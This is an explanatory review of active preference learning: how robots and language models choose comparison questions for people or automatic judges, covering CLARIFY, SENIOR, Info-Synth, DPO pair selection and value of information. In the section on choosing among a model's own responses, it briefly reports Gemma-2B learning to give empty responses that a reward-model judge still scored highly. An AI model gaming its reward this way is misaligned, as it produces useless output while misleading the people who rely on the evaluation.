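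Mu and colleagues tested the rule with the simulated teacher described earlier, which guesses when two movements earn similar rewards. The share of queries in which this teacher could tell the movements apart rose from 24% to 46% on one task and from 33% to 48% on another. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, it rose only from 36% to 38% and from 25% to 29%. Even with the rule, the teacher guessed on more than half of the queries on each task.

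S-EPOA nevertheless learned better than four existing methods on most tasks. The practice phase accounts for some of this advantage. In a test on one task, it helped under either selection rule, and the new rule brought a further improvement. S-EPOA's lead over SURF, a method that selects by disagreement, was 4% to 21% with budgets of 500 to 10,000 queries, but each lead was smaller than the spread between runs for at least one of the two methods.

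### Learning from skipped questions

S-EPOA assumes that people can tell two behaviours apart when their estimated rewards differ. A program can instead learn from the questions that people skip. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, do this for a robot that learns from a fixed collection of recorded movements:

1. The program asks about a random batch of pairs. The person picks the better clip or skips the pair as too close to call.
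2. It trains a network that places every clip as a point on a map. The training pushes two clips apart if the person could choose between them and pulls them together if the person skipped.
3. For each new pair, the program measures the distance between the two points and checks how often people answered earlier pairs at that distance. It randomly discards most pairs at distances where people tended to skip.
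4. Among the remaining pairs, it asks about those on which three copies of the reward model disagree most. Then it updates the map and the reward model.

Step 2 needs a second training goal, because a network that only pulled skipped pairs together could put all those clips in the same spot. The program therefore also takes two answered pairs at a time and arranges their clips so that the two winners are closer to each other, and the two losers are closer to each other, than either winner is to the other pair's loser. The number of combinations grows with the square of the number of answers, which makes better use of a small dataset.

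The filter in step 3 strongly favors distances at which people answered more of the pairs. Let c be the share of pairs at a given distance that people answered. For each distance, the program calculates c − (1 − c), replacing negative values with zero, and c / (1 − c). It rescales each quantity to sum to 1 over all distances, then keeps a pair with probability proportional to the average of the two. Suppose people answered 20% of pairs at short distances, 60% at medium distances and 90% at long ones. The program is then about 5 times as likely to keep a long-distance pair as a medium one, and about 70 times as likely to keep it as a short one.

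In the main tests, a simulated teacher skipped a pair of clips if their rewards differed by less than a set share of the average clip's reward, 50% in one version and 70% in another. The program controlled robot arms in seven tasks and simulated walkers or runners in two. CLARIFY had the best average result in 17 of the 18 comparisons with five existing methods. With the 50% setting, its success rate on the arm tasks averaged 58%, compared with 46% for OPRL, which selects pairs by disagreement alone, and 87% for a program that had access to the true reward.

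CLARIFY's tests also show how much selecting for disagreement contributes to the problem, which the S-EPOA results left unclear. Across four tasks, the simulated teacher could answer 13% to 32% of the pairs that OPRL selected for disagreement, 32% to 50% of those from two methods that do not select for it, and 47% to 76% of CLARIFY's.

### CLARIFY's tests with people

Mu and colleagues ran three experiments with human labellers, who watched 1.5-second clips and could skip. The tasks had written priorities. For the walker, labellers had to judge the robots first on how stably they stood, then on how fast or smoothly they moved, and then on posture.

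One experiment checked whether people behave like the simulated teacher. In each of three runs, labellers judged 20 pairs at each of three differences in reward. The tasks were turning a dial, hammering a nail and walking. As the difference in reward grew, the labellers skipped fewer pairs and their answers matched the programmed reward more often. A second experiment compared CLARIFY's queries with OPRL's on the same tasks, with 20 answers per method in each of three runs. The labellers could answer more of CLARIFY's queries and answered them more accurately.

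The remaining experiment trained the walker from human answers, with 100 queries in each of three runs per method.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL (disagreement alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered, not skipped | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the programmed reward | 87% | 67% |
| Total reward earned by the trained walker | 421 | 266 |

At these rates, 100 queries from CLARIFY produce about 55 right answers and 8 wrong ones, while 100 from OPRL produce about 36 right and 18 wrong. Labellers skipped the OPRL queries they found unclear and still answered a third of the rest wrong.

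The differences in accuracy and in the walker's reward are large compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in skipping is not. Three runs are few for any of these measures. The labellers were the researchers, and they do not report being blinded to which method had chosen each pair. Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that a selection rule can improve both the accuracy of people's answers and the robot's performance.

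### Selecting clips with visible motion

The *SENIOR* method needs neither skipped questions nor estimated rewards, because it looks only at how the robot's hand moves. It applies two filters to random pairs of clips:

- **Amount of motion.** The program estimates how densely the hand's positions cluster within each clip. A hand that stays in one place produces a dense cluster. The pair's score is 1 divided by the total density over both clips, and the program keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.
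- **Direction.** For each remaining clip, it finds the main line along which the hand moved and represents it by an arrow of length 1. It multiplies the two arrows to get the cosine of the angle between them and asks about the pairs with the lowest values.

The cosine is 1 if both clips move right, and 0 if one moves right and the other moves up. But the standard calculation of a main line does not determine which end the arrow points to. Unless the program sets the arrow's direction in some other way, two clips that both move right could get a cosine of −1, as if they moved in opposite directions.

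On six simulated tasks with a robot arm, a version of *SENIOR* reached an average success rate of 97%. The method it was built on, which selects by disagreement, reached 54%, and the best of the other methods reached 70%. On a task with a door lock, this version of *SENIOR* came close to 100% with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. The full method also rewards the robot for exploring unfamiliar places similar to those in clips that people have judged, so the gains don't come from the selection rule alone.

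A simulated teacher, rather than a person, answered these questions. It always preferred the clip with the higher reward, however small the difference, so easier questions could not have made its answers more accurate. The clips that *SENIOR* selected must have helped for another reason, perhaps because the program learns more about the task from a moving hand than from a still one. When the researchers made 10% of the answers wrong, performance fell sharply. Accurate answers therefore matter, but this result does not show that people would answer *SENIOR*'s questions accurately.

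Visible motion is also a poor guide to some preferences. An owner may want the robot to stand still while a child walks past, but this rule would rarely show a clip of that.

### Constructing options at the right distance

A program that constructs its queries can choose how far apart to put the options. In an early design, Nadagouda and colleagues multiply the usual difference in value by a confidence function h, which is low when the two items are too close together or too far apart and peaks in between. The program first chooses a dividing line between the items that makes either answer equally likely and cuts across the direction of greatest uncertainty. It then places the items on either side of that line, separated by the distance at which h is largest.

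The 2026 version replaces h with the answer model from earlier, in which noise grows with the squared distance from the person's ideal point. If the two options lie at distances d₁ and d₂ from that point, then

P(the person chooses option 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−f), where f = (d₂² − d₁²) / (σ√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴)),

and σ sets the amount of noise. The algorithm, Info-Synth, has four steps:

1. Calculate the average μ of the program's belief about the ideal point, and the direction v in which that belief is most spread out.
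2. Put the midpoint of the query at μ, which makes the two answers equally likely.
3. Try different distances r along v, and keep the one at which people with ideals drawn from the belief would be least uncertain about their answers.
4. Ask about μ + rv and μ − rv, then update the belief.

Suppose a robot's belief about the ideal speed is centred on 5 metres per second, but its owner's ideal is 6. Under the model with σ at 0.3, the owner has a 71% chance of choosing the better speed from 4.9 and 5.1, a 97% chance from 4 and 6, and an 84% chance from 0 and 10. The pair with the middle distance between its speeds is the easiest, as intended.

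The formula's weakness is that it depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so shrinking everything in proportion leaves the probabilities unchanged. An owner whose ideal is exactly 5.1 has a 97% chance of choosing 5.1 over 4.9, the same as in the easy question above. As the robot becomes more certain, Info-Synth shrinks the gap between the options in proportion, and the model still predicts clear answers. Info-Synth would eventually ask about two speeds that nobody can tell apart. The earlier design avoids this because h depends on the distance between the items themselves.

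In simulations with four features, Info-Synth located the person's ideal point more accurately than random queries or an older synthesis method did. The comparison with the older method is not entirely fair, because Nadagouda and colleagues generated the answers from their own model, which the older method was not designed for. At a very low noise level, Info-Synth and the older method did about equally well.

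Many programs can only use items that already exist, such as written summaries. Replacing each constructed item with its nearest real neighbour can ruin the query, because the new pair may have a different midpoint and direction. The early design did much worse with 25 available items than with 1,000. The 2026 version therefore searches for real pairs that preserve the midpoint and the difference, then calculates the information gain only for the most promising ones. On summaries of Reddit posts, this predicted one user's choices, taken from an existing dataset, about as well as scoring every available pair, and took much less time. In a test that tuned the controller of a simulated mobile robot, Info-Synth produced the smallest tracking errors. None of these experiments tested whether people become less reliable when the options are far apart.

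### Subtracting a cost for difficulty

A program can also leave the answer model alone and charge for difficulty separately. Bıyık and colleagues pick the question with the highest value of

information gain − cost,

where the cost may stand for the time an answer takes or for how hard the question is to interpret. The program stops when even the best question has a negative value. They prove that stopping is then optimal. On average, a question cannot become more informative after other answers have come in, so if no single question is worth its cost now, no series of questions is either. The argument assumes that the costs stay the same. If people get better with practice, as some of the Dutch respondents did, later questions become cheaper and the program may stop too soon.

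One of their costs favours pairs that differ mainly in a single feature:

cost = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference),

where the differences ignore plus and minus signs and ε is a constant that controls when to stop. A pair that differs by 2 in speed and 0.2 in safety costs ε − 1.8. The path that saves 5 units of time but loses 4.9 of safety costs ε − 0.1, which is 1.7 more. Since one answer to a choice between two options can provide at most 1 bit, the second pair can never win, however informative it is. A designer who still wants some questions about tradeoffs would have to give the cost a smaller weight.

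Bıyık and colleagues tested this cost on 100 simulated users, after using 100 others to set ε. The program stopped close to the best point in all four simulated tasks. Their volunteers never answered questions chosen with this cost, so the study provides no evidence that people find those questions easier.

They also suggest weighting the human's uncertainty in the information gain. The question about the quick and safe paths, with three equally likely weights on safety, had a gain of 0.40 bits, which is 1.00 bit of robot uncertainty minus 0.60 bits of human uncertainty. Another question might have 0.60 bits of robot uncertainty and 0.25 bits of human uncertainty, for a gain of 0.35. The usual rule selects the question about the two paths. If human uncertainty counts double, that question scores −0.20 and the easier one scores 0.10. This adjustment still relies on the answer model to predict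 which questions are hard.

### Asking a similar question or a different person

If an answer looks wrong, the program can ask about something similar. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) applies this idea to labelling images. It starts from a method that tries to cover the whole collection, counting an image as covered once a similar image has been labelled. A wrong label still counts as coverage, so the program stops asking about that region even though it has learned the wrong label for it.

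The method checks the labels after each batch. One version of the check trains several simple classifiers on different parts of the data and flags a label if fewer than half of them agree with it. An image with a flagged label no longer covers its neighbours, so the program will choose another image from the same region rather than repeat the original question, on which the same annotator would probably make the same mistake.

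In some regions, all the images are hard to label, so asking about another one may produce another wrong label. A weighted version therefore gives less weight to images near a flagged one when choosing where to ask next. If the program estimates that 40% of all labels are wrong, each of these nearby images counts as 0.6 of an image.

The method improved on the one it extends when 20% to 80% of the labels had artificial errors. In a more realistic test, people had labelled small images in 100 categories and got 40.2% of the labels wrong. The weighted version generally did best on these, but only by a small margin. Using the check in a study of preferences would add the risk of treating a person's honest but unusual preference as an error, because Shafir and colleagues detect errors by comparing a label with what similar cases suggest.

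When several people are available, the program can choose who answers as well as what to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator j a reliability number βⱼ, which multiplies the difference in value. The information in an answer is then βⱼ²p(1 − p)x². The table compares two annotators, with x set to 1.

| Advantage in value | Information from an annotator with β = 1 | Information from an annotator with β = 2 |
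|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

The more reliable annotator's answer is four times as informative on the near-tie but less informative on the easy question, because there it is nearly certain in advance. The program should therefore send hard questions to its most reliable annotators and easy ones to the others. Newer methods also let an annotator's reliability vary with the type of prompt.

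Reliability is hard to separate from values. A person who cares little about the difference between two responses will answer inconsistently and get a low β. If the program then asks other people instead, it will learn mostly from those with strong views. This is a problem for a chatbot meant to serve everyone, but it doesn't arise for the kitchen robot, which has only one owner to ask.

### Do easy questions leave the hard tradeoffs unlearned?

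The main objection to all these designs is that a program may avoid the questions it most needs to ask. Suppose the robot asks only about paths that differ in one feature. The owner always chooses the faster of two equally safe paths and the safer of two equally fast ones. These answers show that the owner likes both speed and safety, but they fit any positive weights on the two, so the robot still cannot tell how much risk the owner would accept to save a minute.

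Under the logistic model, the robot could work out the weights from how often the owner makes mistakes on each kind of question. But it can't do this if the questions are so easy that the owner makes none.

CLARIFY could also learn to avoid asking about an owner's real dilemmas. The owner may skip a pair because the paths look alike, or because one is much faster and the other much safer and the choice is agonising. In both cases, the program moves the two paths closer together on its map and avoids similar pairs in future.

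An experiment in the CLARIFY paper that bears on part of this objection compared the full method with a version that simply chose the pairs most likely to be clear. With the simulated teacher, success fell from 77.5% to 61% at turning a dial and from 68% to 49% at sweeping an object into place. OPRL, which chooses for disagreement alone, had reached 57% and 61% on these tasks. Choosing for clarity alone therefore worked about as well as choosing for disagreement alone, and both were worse than the combination. These results favor filtering out unclear pairs over choosing the clearest ones, which Mu and colleagues think were too similar to one another.

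*SENIOR* tests more strictly whether filtering does harm, because its simulated teacher could answer every question correctly. Avoiding close pairs therefore could not make the answers more accurate and could only lose information. Yet the selection rule still did better than selection by disagreement without the exploration bonus, so the program does not seem to have missed anything important by avoiding close pairs on those six tasks.

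But those tasks have one clear goal, such as opening a door or closing a window. Success depends on telling good movements from bad ones, and getting a near-tie wrong does little harm. None of these studies tested a filter on people who had to weigh competing values, as in the kidney dilemmas, or on a task where the order of every pair matters, as in Zhao and Jun's work, so the objection remains open for such cases.

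A program can reduce the risk by keeping the tradeoff but making it lopsided. Suppose the robot estimates that the owner would accept a loss of at most about 5 units of safety to save 5 units of time. It can ask one question in which the quick path loses 2.8 units of safety and another in which it loses 7.2. If the estimate is right, the owner chooses the quick path 90% of the time in the first question and 10% in the second. According to the first table, 28 such answers provide about as much information about the weight on time as 10 answers at the exact tie, and the owner never has to face the hardest version of the choice.

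## Does choosing the questions beat random choice when language models learn from preferences?

Choosing the questions can help a language model a great deal, but choosing them by uncertainty often works no better than choosing at random. The clearest gains come from pairing a good response with a much worse one.

Researchers must choose which prompts to use and which two responses to each prompt to compare. *Active Preference Learning* programs usually generate several responses per prompt, so they have many possible pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) distinguishes this problem from selecting part of a dataset that already has labels. Training on part of a labelled dataset takes less computation but saves no annotation, because the labels already exist.

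Most studies of this problem train the model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO treats the value of a response as

β × log(its probability under the model in training / its probability under the original model),

where β is a constant. The margin of a pair is the value of the preferred response minus the value of the rejected one. DPO puts the margin into the logistic formula and adjusts the model to make the observed choice more likely. The adjustment is larger when the choice was unexpected, because it is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice.

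### Choosing among a model's own responses

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, which kept generating new responses as they learned. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions, and from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Automatic judges supplied the preferences: three reward models and three versions of GPT-5. The active method had two steps:

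1. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from how improbable the model finds its own responses.
2. Among the pairs of responses to those prompts, ask about the ones that differ most in value according to the model.

The comparison method drew pairs at random and had the same labelling budget. The table shows how often a GPT-5 judge preferred the model's response after this training to its response before.

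| Task | Judge | Model | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Following instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Following instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Following instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

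Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Each average comes from three runs, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Active selection also took 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time matters less when people supply the labels, because good human annotation typically costs far more than the computation (*ActiveDPO*, 2025).

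A high win rate did not always mean a better model. In one run, Gemma-2B learned to give empty responses, and the reward model that judged it still gave them a win rate above 70%. Active selection seemed to prevent such collapses in Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With two of the judges, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 10 and 12 percentage points under random selection but barely changed under active selection. On the instruction task, however, models collapsed under both methods.

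Oh and colleagues suggest that selection adds little because modern models have already learned so much in their initial training. The models' responses are varied and relevant, so a random pair is already a good training example.

The selection rule may also be to blame. When training starts, the model is identical to the original, so every response has a value of 0 and the second step has no basis for choosing between pairs. Later, it picks the pairs that differ most in value. These are the pairs whose answers the model predicts most confidently, and an answer that confirms a confident prediction changes the model very little. Only the choice of prompts is based on uncertainty, although Oh and colleagues call the method uncertainty-based, so the experiment does not test asking about near-ties. *CoAct* (2026) credits the same earlier work with the opposite rule, which picks the pairs whose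 order the model predicts least confidently.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method on two datasets, and that models with 70 billion parameters or more might behave differently.

### Choosing among responses from many models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found large gains from some selection rules and losses from others. The researchers had 30 language models from 12 families respond to the UltraFeedback prompts. An ensemble of small networks estimated each response's value and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule then picked one pair of responses per prompt. A large language model scored both responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the one with the higher average counted as preferred. The researchers updated the ensemble after each batch.

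Melikidze and colleagues used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvements over the starting model in percentage points.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Average gain on four benchmarks (DPO) | Gain in reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest range of plausible choice probabilities | 1.6 | 29.7 |
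| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that each look best in a random draw from the program's belief | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably good response and its strongest rival | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | The best response in one random draw and the worst in another | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible difference in value | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small model of the same family | 13.7 | 10.0 |

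Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points on the benchmarks or 2 points for the reward model. By that standard, InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did worse than random selection under DPO. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are designed to find the best response, so they often pair two strong responses, which leaves little difference to learn from. InfoMax did at least as well as random selection for the reward model, so a selection rule that works poorly for DPO can still be adequate for learning what the judge prefers.

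DRTS and DeltaUCB, which seek large differences, did well at both. DPO produced a better model with 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs than with 60,000 random ones. But the gains varied by test. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares responses, DRTS gained 25.9 points and random selection gained 7.7. On mathematics problems, DRTS gained 5.5 points and random selection gained 2.4.

DeltaQwen had the highest DPO score, although it uses no questions and just treats the larger model's response as better. Much of the benefit under DPO may therefore come from showing the model strong and weak writing side by side, which requires no new information about anyone's preferences. DeltaQwen's reward model was poor, and its advantage disappeared under two other training methods, IPO and SimPO. Random selection did much better with those methods than with DPO, but only with large datasets.

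### Why the two results differ

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Selecting for uncertainty brought no reliable gain under DPO in either paper, and the large gains in *ActiveUltraFeedback* came from selecting for differences in quality.

The most likely reason only one of them found large gains is that their pools of responses differed. Suppose the values of 30 responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. If the responses come from models of very different ability and their values have a standard deviation of 2, two random responses differ by 2.3 on average, and the best and worst differ by 8.2. If the responses come from one model and the standard deviation is 0.25, these differences are only 0.3 and 1.0, so even a perfect selection rule could find only a modest difference.

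The rules also estimated value differently. Melikidze and colleagues used an ensemble that learned from the judge's earlier answers, while Oh and colleagues used the margins of the model being trained. Melikidze and colleagues also kept every prompt, so their rules could not concentrate on an unusual group of prompts. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since the largest models had 7 billion parameters in one study and 8 billion in the other.

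In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that their program needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match one that learned from 200,000. All the responses came from a single model of 9 billion parameters. Their program chose pairs according to its uncertainty about their value, but it also updated the language model continually and used a small change to the training formula that prevents collapse. The other program collected all its labels before updating the model. The more than tenfold saving therefore cannot be credited to the choice of questions alone. Their claim that the saving would reach a thousandfold with a million labels is an extrapolation.

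### Do difficult pairs help or harm training?

Several studies find that DPO works poorly on close or difficult pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the scores language models had given the two responses. About half of the pairs differed by less than 1 point. When they trained models on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, performance fell as the pairs got closer. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also reports poor results from pairs with small differences in estimated reward, but even the worst choice of pairs left the model no worse than before DPO.

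*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for prompts. Models learned more from prompts whose responses differed widely in quality than from randomly chosen prompts. "Are you an AI assistant?" produces similar answers, while "How to hack a computer?" may produce anything from a refusal to full instructions. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts whose responses differed most in quality gave better results than training on the whole dataset.

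Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, report the opposite. They used a model already trained on preferences to calculate the margin of every labelled pair, and kept the 10% with the smallest margins. On four datasets, this beat a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points in win rate under DPO and by 1.3 to 4.0 points in reward-model accuracy.

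Qi and colleagues argue that small margins produce large adjustments, while Guo and colleagues prove that prompts whose responses are all nearly tied produce small ones. Both can be true because a single label on a near-tie can change the model strongly, but either response is about equally likely to win, so the effects of many such labels largely cancel. Qi and colleagues' argument also leaves out how similar the two responses are. As with Fisher information, if they are almost identical, even an unexpected label has little effect.

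These studies also define "difficult" differently. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, so a pair with a margin of −2 comes before an exact tie. Their selection can therefore consist largely of pairs where the model scores the rejected response well above the preferred one. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define difficulty by the loss on pairs that a model has not trained on. This loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at a tie and 2.13 at a margin of −2, so the two definitions rank pairs in the same order if the margins come from the same model.

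Qi and colleagues choose pairs from the difficult end, yet Gao and colleagues improved win rates by 9% to 16% by leaving out the difficult pairs. Both papers used UltraFeedback, but they differed in the model that ranked the pairs, the model they trained and the share of the data they kept, and any of these might matter. When Qi and colleagues tried Gao and colleagues' method on a 10% budget, it did slightly worse than random selection on UltraFeedback. It is therefore unclear whether choosing pairs on which the model and the label disagree helps or hurts.

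Gao and colleagues also tested whether wrong labels explained the harm. They reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, and performance did not recover, which counts against the idea that most of those labels were wrong. But half of them could still have been wrong, as one would expect from guesses at near-ties, because reversing them all would then leave half wrong. Gao and colleagues prefer the explanation that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. A model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. Larger models may therefore have less reason to avoid difficult pairs.

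Pang and colleagues found a use for close pairs even in small models. When two responses are similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, as long as it lowers that of the rejected one more. They therefore applied DPO only to the easier pairs, then trained the model to imitate the preferred response in the 7,387 closest pairs. This improved on ordinary DPO on three benchmarks. Because imitation ignores the rejected response, the benefit came from training on a good response rather than from the comparison. A wrong label also does little harm, because the other response was almost as good.

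### Did people answer the selected questions?

None of these experiments chose questions with a selection rule and then put them to people. Language models or reward models supplied nearly all the labels, including UltraFeedback's, which Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe as human.

An automatic judge makes errors, but it does not get tired or lose concentration. Melikidze and colleagues' judge scores each response separately, so picking a winner is no harder when the scores differ by a fraction of a point than when they differ by three points. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would answer the selected questions worse than random ones.

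This omission may understate the case for large differences. Annotators agree more often when their preferences are strong, so people would probably answer the questions from DRTS and DeltaUCB more reliably than random ones. They would probably be less reliable on the pairs of strong responses that double Thompson sampling selects, and that method already did worse than random selection with an automatic judge.

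Asghari and colleagues simulated a person with a reward model trained on real human feedback, and it made mistakes at the rates given by the logistic formula. But the learning program used the same formula, as in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, so a long or unfamiliar response was never harder to judge than the formula predicted.

A few studies do use human labels. SHP, one of Qi and colleagues' datasets, contains 385,000 human preferences. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins led to a win rate of 17.9% on this dataset, compared with 16.6% for random pairs. *ActiveDPO* begins with two datasets of human feedback, but a reward model labels the new responses that its language model generates. As in Zhao and Jun's test on chatbot responses, people had answered before any program chose the questions.

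### When people really disagree

A split vote does not always mean that someone made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal if it comes from people's beliefs and experiences.

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that ordinary uncertainty sampling is unsuitable when people really do want different things. If half of all people prefer a blunt answer to a medical question and half prefer a gentle one, a model that has learned this perfectly will still predict 50%, so uncertainty sampling will keep selecting that comparison.

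Gruber and colleagues describe a remedy that first trains a second model to predict how much annotators will disagree. The program then asks about cases where its own entropy differs most from the predicted entropy of the annotators. On the medical question both are 1 bit, so the program skips it. If its own entropy is 1 bit but the second model predicts that annotators will be nearly unanimous, the program asks the question. This resembles information gain, except that the program learns people's uncertainty from data instead of calculating it from an answer model. This requires several people's answers to at least some of the questions.

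Three people per question are not enough to tell real disagreement from mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) makes this point about a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, where a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference in standards or one annotator's misreading. Suppose everyone prefers response A but each person answers correctly only 80% of the time. Three people will then split 48% of the time. They will split just as often if 80% of people prefer A and nobody makes mistakes. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases. In the first case, a person's two answers would agree only 68% of the time if the answers were independent. In the second, they would always agree.

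Majority voting hides the difference. If 80% of people prefer A, the majority of three annotators will pick A about 90% of the time, so a reward model trained on majority votes will overestimate the agreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping each annotator's label, so that a reward model can represent a range of preferences instead of a single score.

If some answers reflect real differences, it also matters whom the program asks. Gruber and colleagues describe methods that choose an annotator along with each question, for instance to make sure minority views are represented. A rule that sends every difficult question to the annotator who agrees most often with the majority would underrepresent those views.

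## When is an unreliable answer still worth asking for?

An unreliable answer is worth asking for if it could change what the program does and the decision matters enough. Most of the selection rules so far measure how much the program learns about the person's values from an answer.

Value of information measures the improvement in the decision instead:

value of information = Σ P(a) × (best expected outcome after answer a) − (best expected outcome now).

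The sum covers every possible answer a, and P(a) is the probability that the person gives it. The "best expected outcome" is the average value to the person of the action that looks best at that point. Decision theorists defined this measure in the 1960s. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) used it to choose questions about people's preferences. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* describes their work as the main exception in a field that had rarely weighed the effort of asking against the quality of the decision. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) call the measure a natural criterion for choosing queries, including when people make mistakes.

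### Napkins and solvent

Suppose the kitchen robot can either fold the napkins or do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0, and folding is worth somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1 to the owner, with every value equally likely. Without an answer, folding is worth 0 on average. With a perfect answer, the robot would fold only when the value is positive. That happens half the time, with an average gain of 0.05, so the answer is worth 0.025. But an owner who follows the logistic choice model would be right only 51% of the time when the options are this close, which reduces the value of the answer to 0.0008.

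The robot must also decide whether to treat a stain on an antique table with a solvent, which is equally likely to restore the table (+100) or ruin it (−100). The owner has never seen the solvent used, and their advice would be right 55% of the time. If they recommend the solvent, using it is worth 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100, or 10 on average. If they advise against it, the robot leaves the table alone. Each answer is equally likely, so asking is worth 5 on average.

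| Question | How often the answer is right | Value of information | Information gain about whether to act (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napkins | 51% | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Napkins | 100% | 0.025 | 1 |
| Solvent | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Solvent | 55% | 5 | 0.007 |
| Solvent | 100% | 50 | 1 |

The two measures can rank the same questions in opposite orders. A perfect answer about the napkins provides about 140 times as much information as a 55% answer about the solvent, but the answer about the solvent is worth 200 times as much. Near-ties therefore rank low on value of information when little is at stake, while strange cases that people judge barely better than chance can rank high. An answer about the solvent would be worth as much as a perfect one about the napkins even if it were right only 50.025% of the time. At exactly 50% it is worth nothing, and the robot has to act on what it already believed.

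Even when the stakes are high, an answer is worth asking for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the robot already thinks the solvent has an 80% chance of working, so using it is worth 60 on average. If an owner who is right 55% of the time advises against it, the chance falls only to 77%. The robot would use the solvent anyway, so asking has no value. One answer would have value only if the owner were right more than 80% of the time.

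The rule can also pass over a question about a potential disaster if doing nothing is safe. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth -100, and the two are equally likely. The robot should then leave the table alone unless the advice to use the solvent is more than 99% reliable, and even a perfect answer would be worth only 0.5. The rule favors questions about strange cases most when the possible gains and losses are large and nearly balance.

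These figures also assume that the robot will face the decision. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the table will get such a stain, the 55% answer is worth 0.0005, less than the unreliable answer about the napkins. A program that constructs hypothetical questions needs to account for this probability, or it will waste the owner's time on dramatic but unlikely events.

### Choosing preference questions by their value

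Chajewska and colleagues applied the rule to advice about prenatal tests, which can detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage. The best choice depends on how a woman weighs the possible outcomes, of which their model had 108. The program asked whether she would prefer a particular outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. People answer such questions most reliably when the odds of the gamble are far from those at which they would find the two options equally good.

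For outcomes whose values are independent, Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable odds to ask about are always ones at which two medical strategies would be equally good. The program therefore asks about the odds at which its recommendation would change, without having to find the person's indifference point. In tests using preferences that 51 pregnant women had given for an earlier study, the odds in the first question were on average 0.41 away from the woman's indifference point, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance fell to 0.13 by the third question and was 0.21 over 20 questions.

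With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. Its recommendations were then 0.01 to 0.04 worse than the best possible ones, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. But the women did not answer the program's questions themselves, and the program treated every answer as correct. The study shows that a question can be valuable even when it is far from a near-tie, but it does not show how well the method works when some answers are wrong.

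In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) explain why valuable questions often have clearly different options. They prove that, if people answer perfectly, the best set of options to offer someone who may keep their favourite is also a best set to ask about. In the earlier speed example, the owner's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot can offer two speeds, it should offer 2.5 and 7.5. The owner's choice is then 1.25 from their ideal on average, compared with 2.5 if the robot moves at 5 without asking, so the question is worth 1.25.

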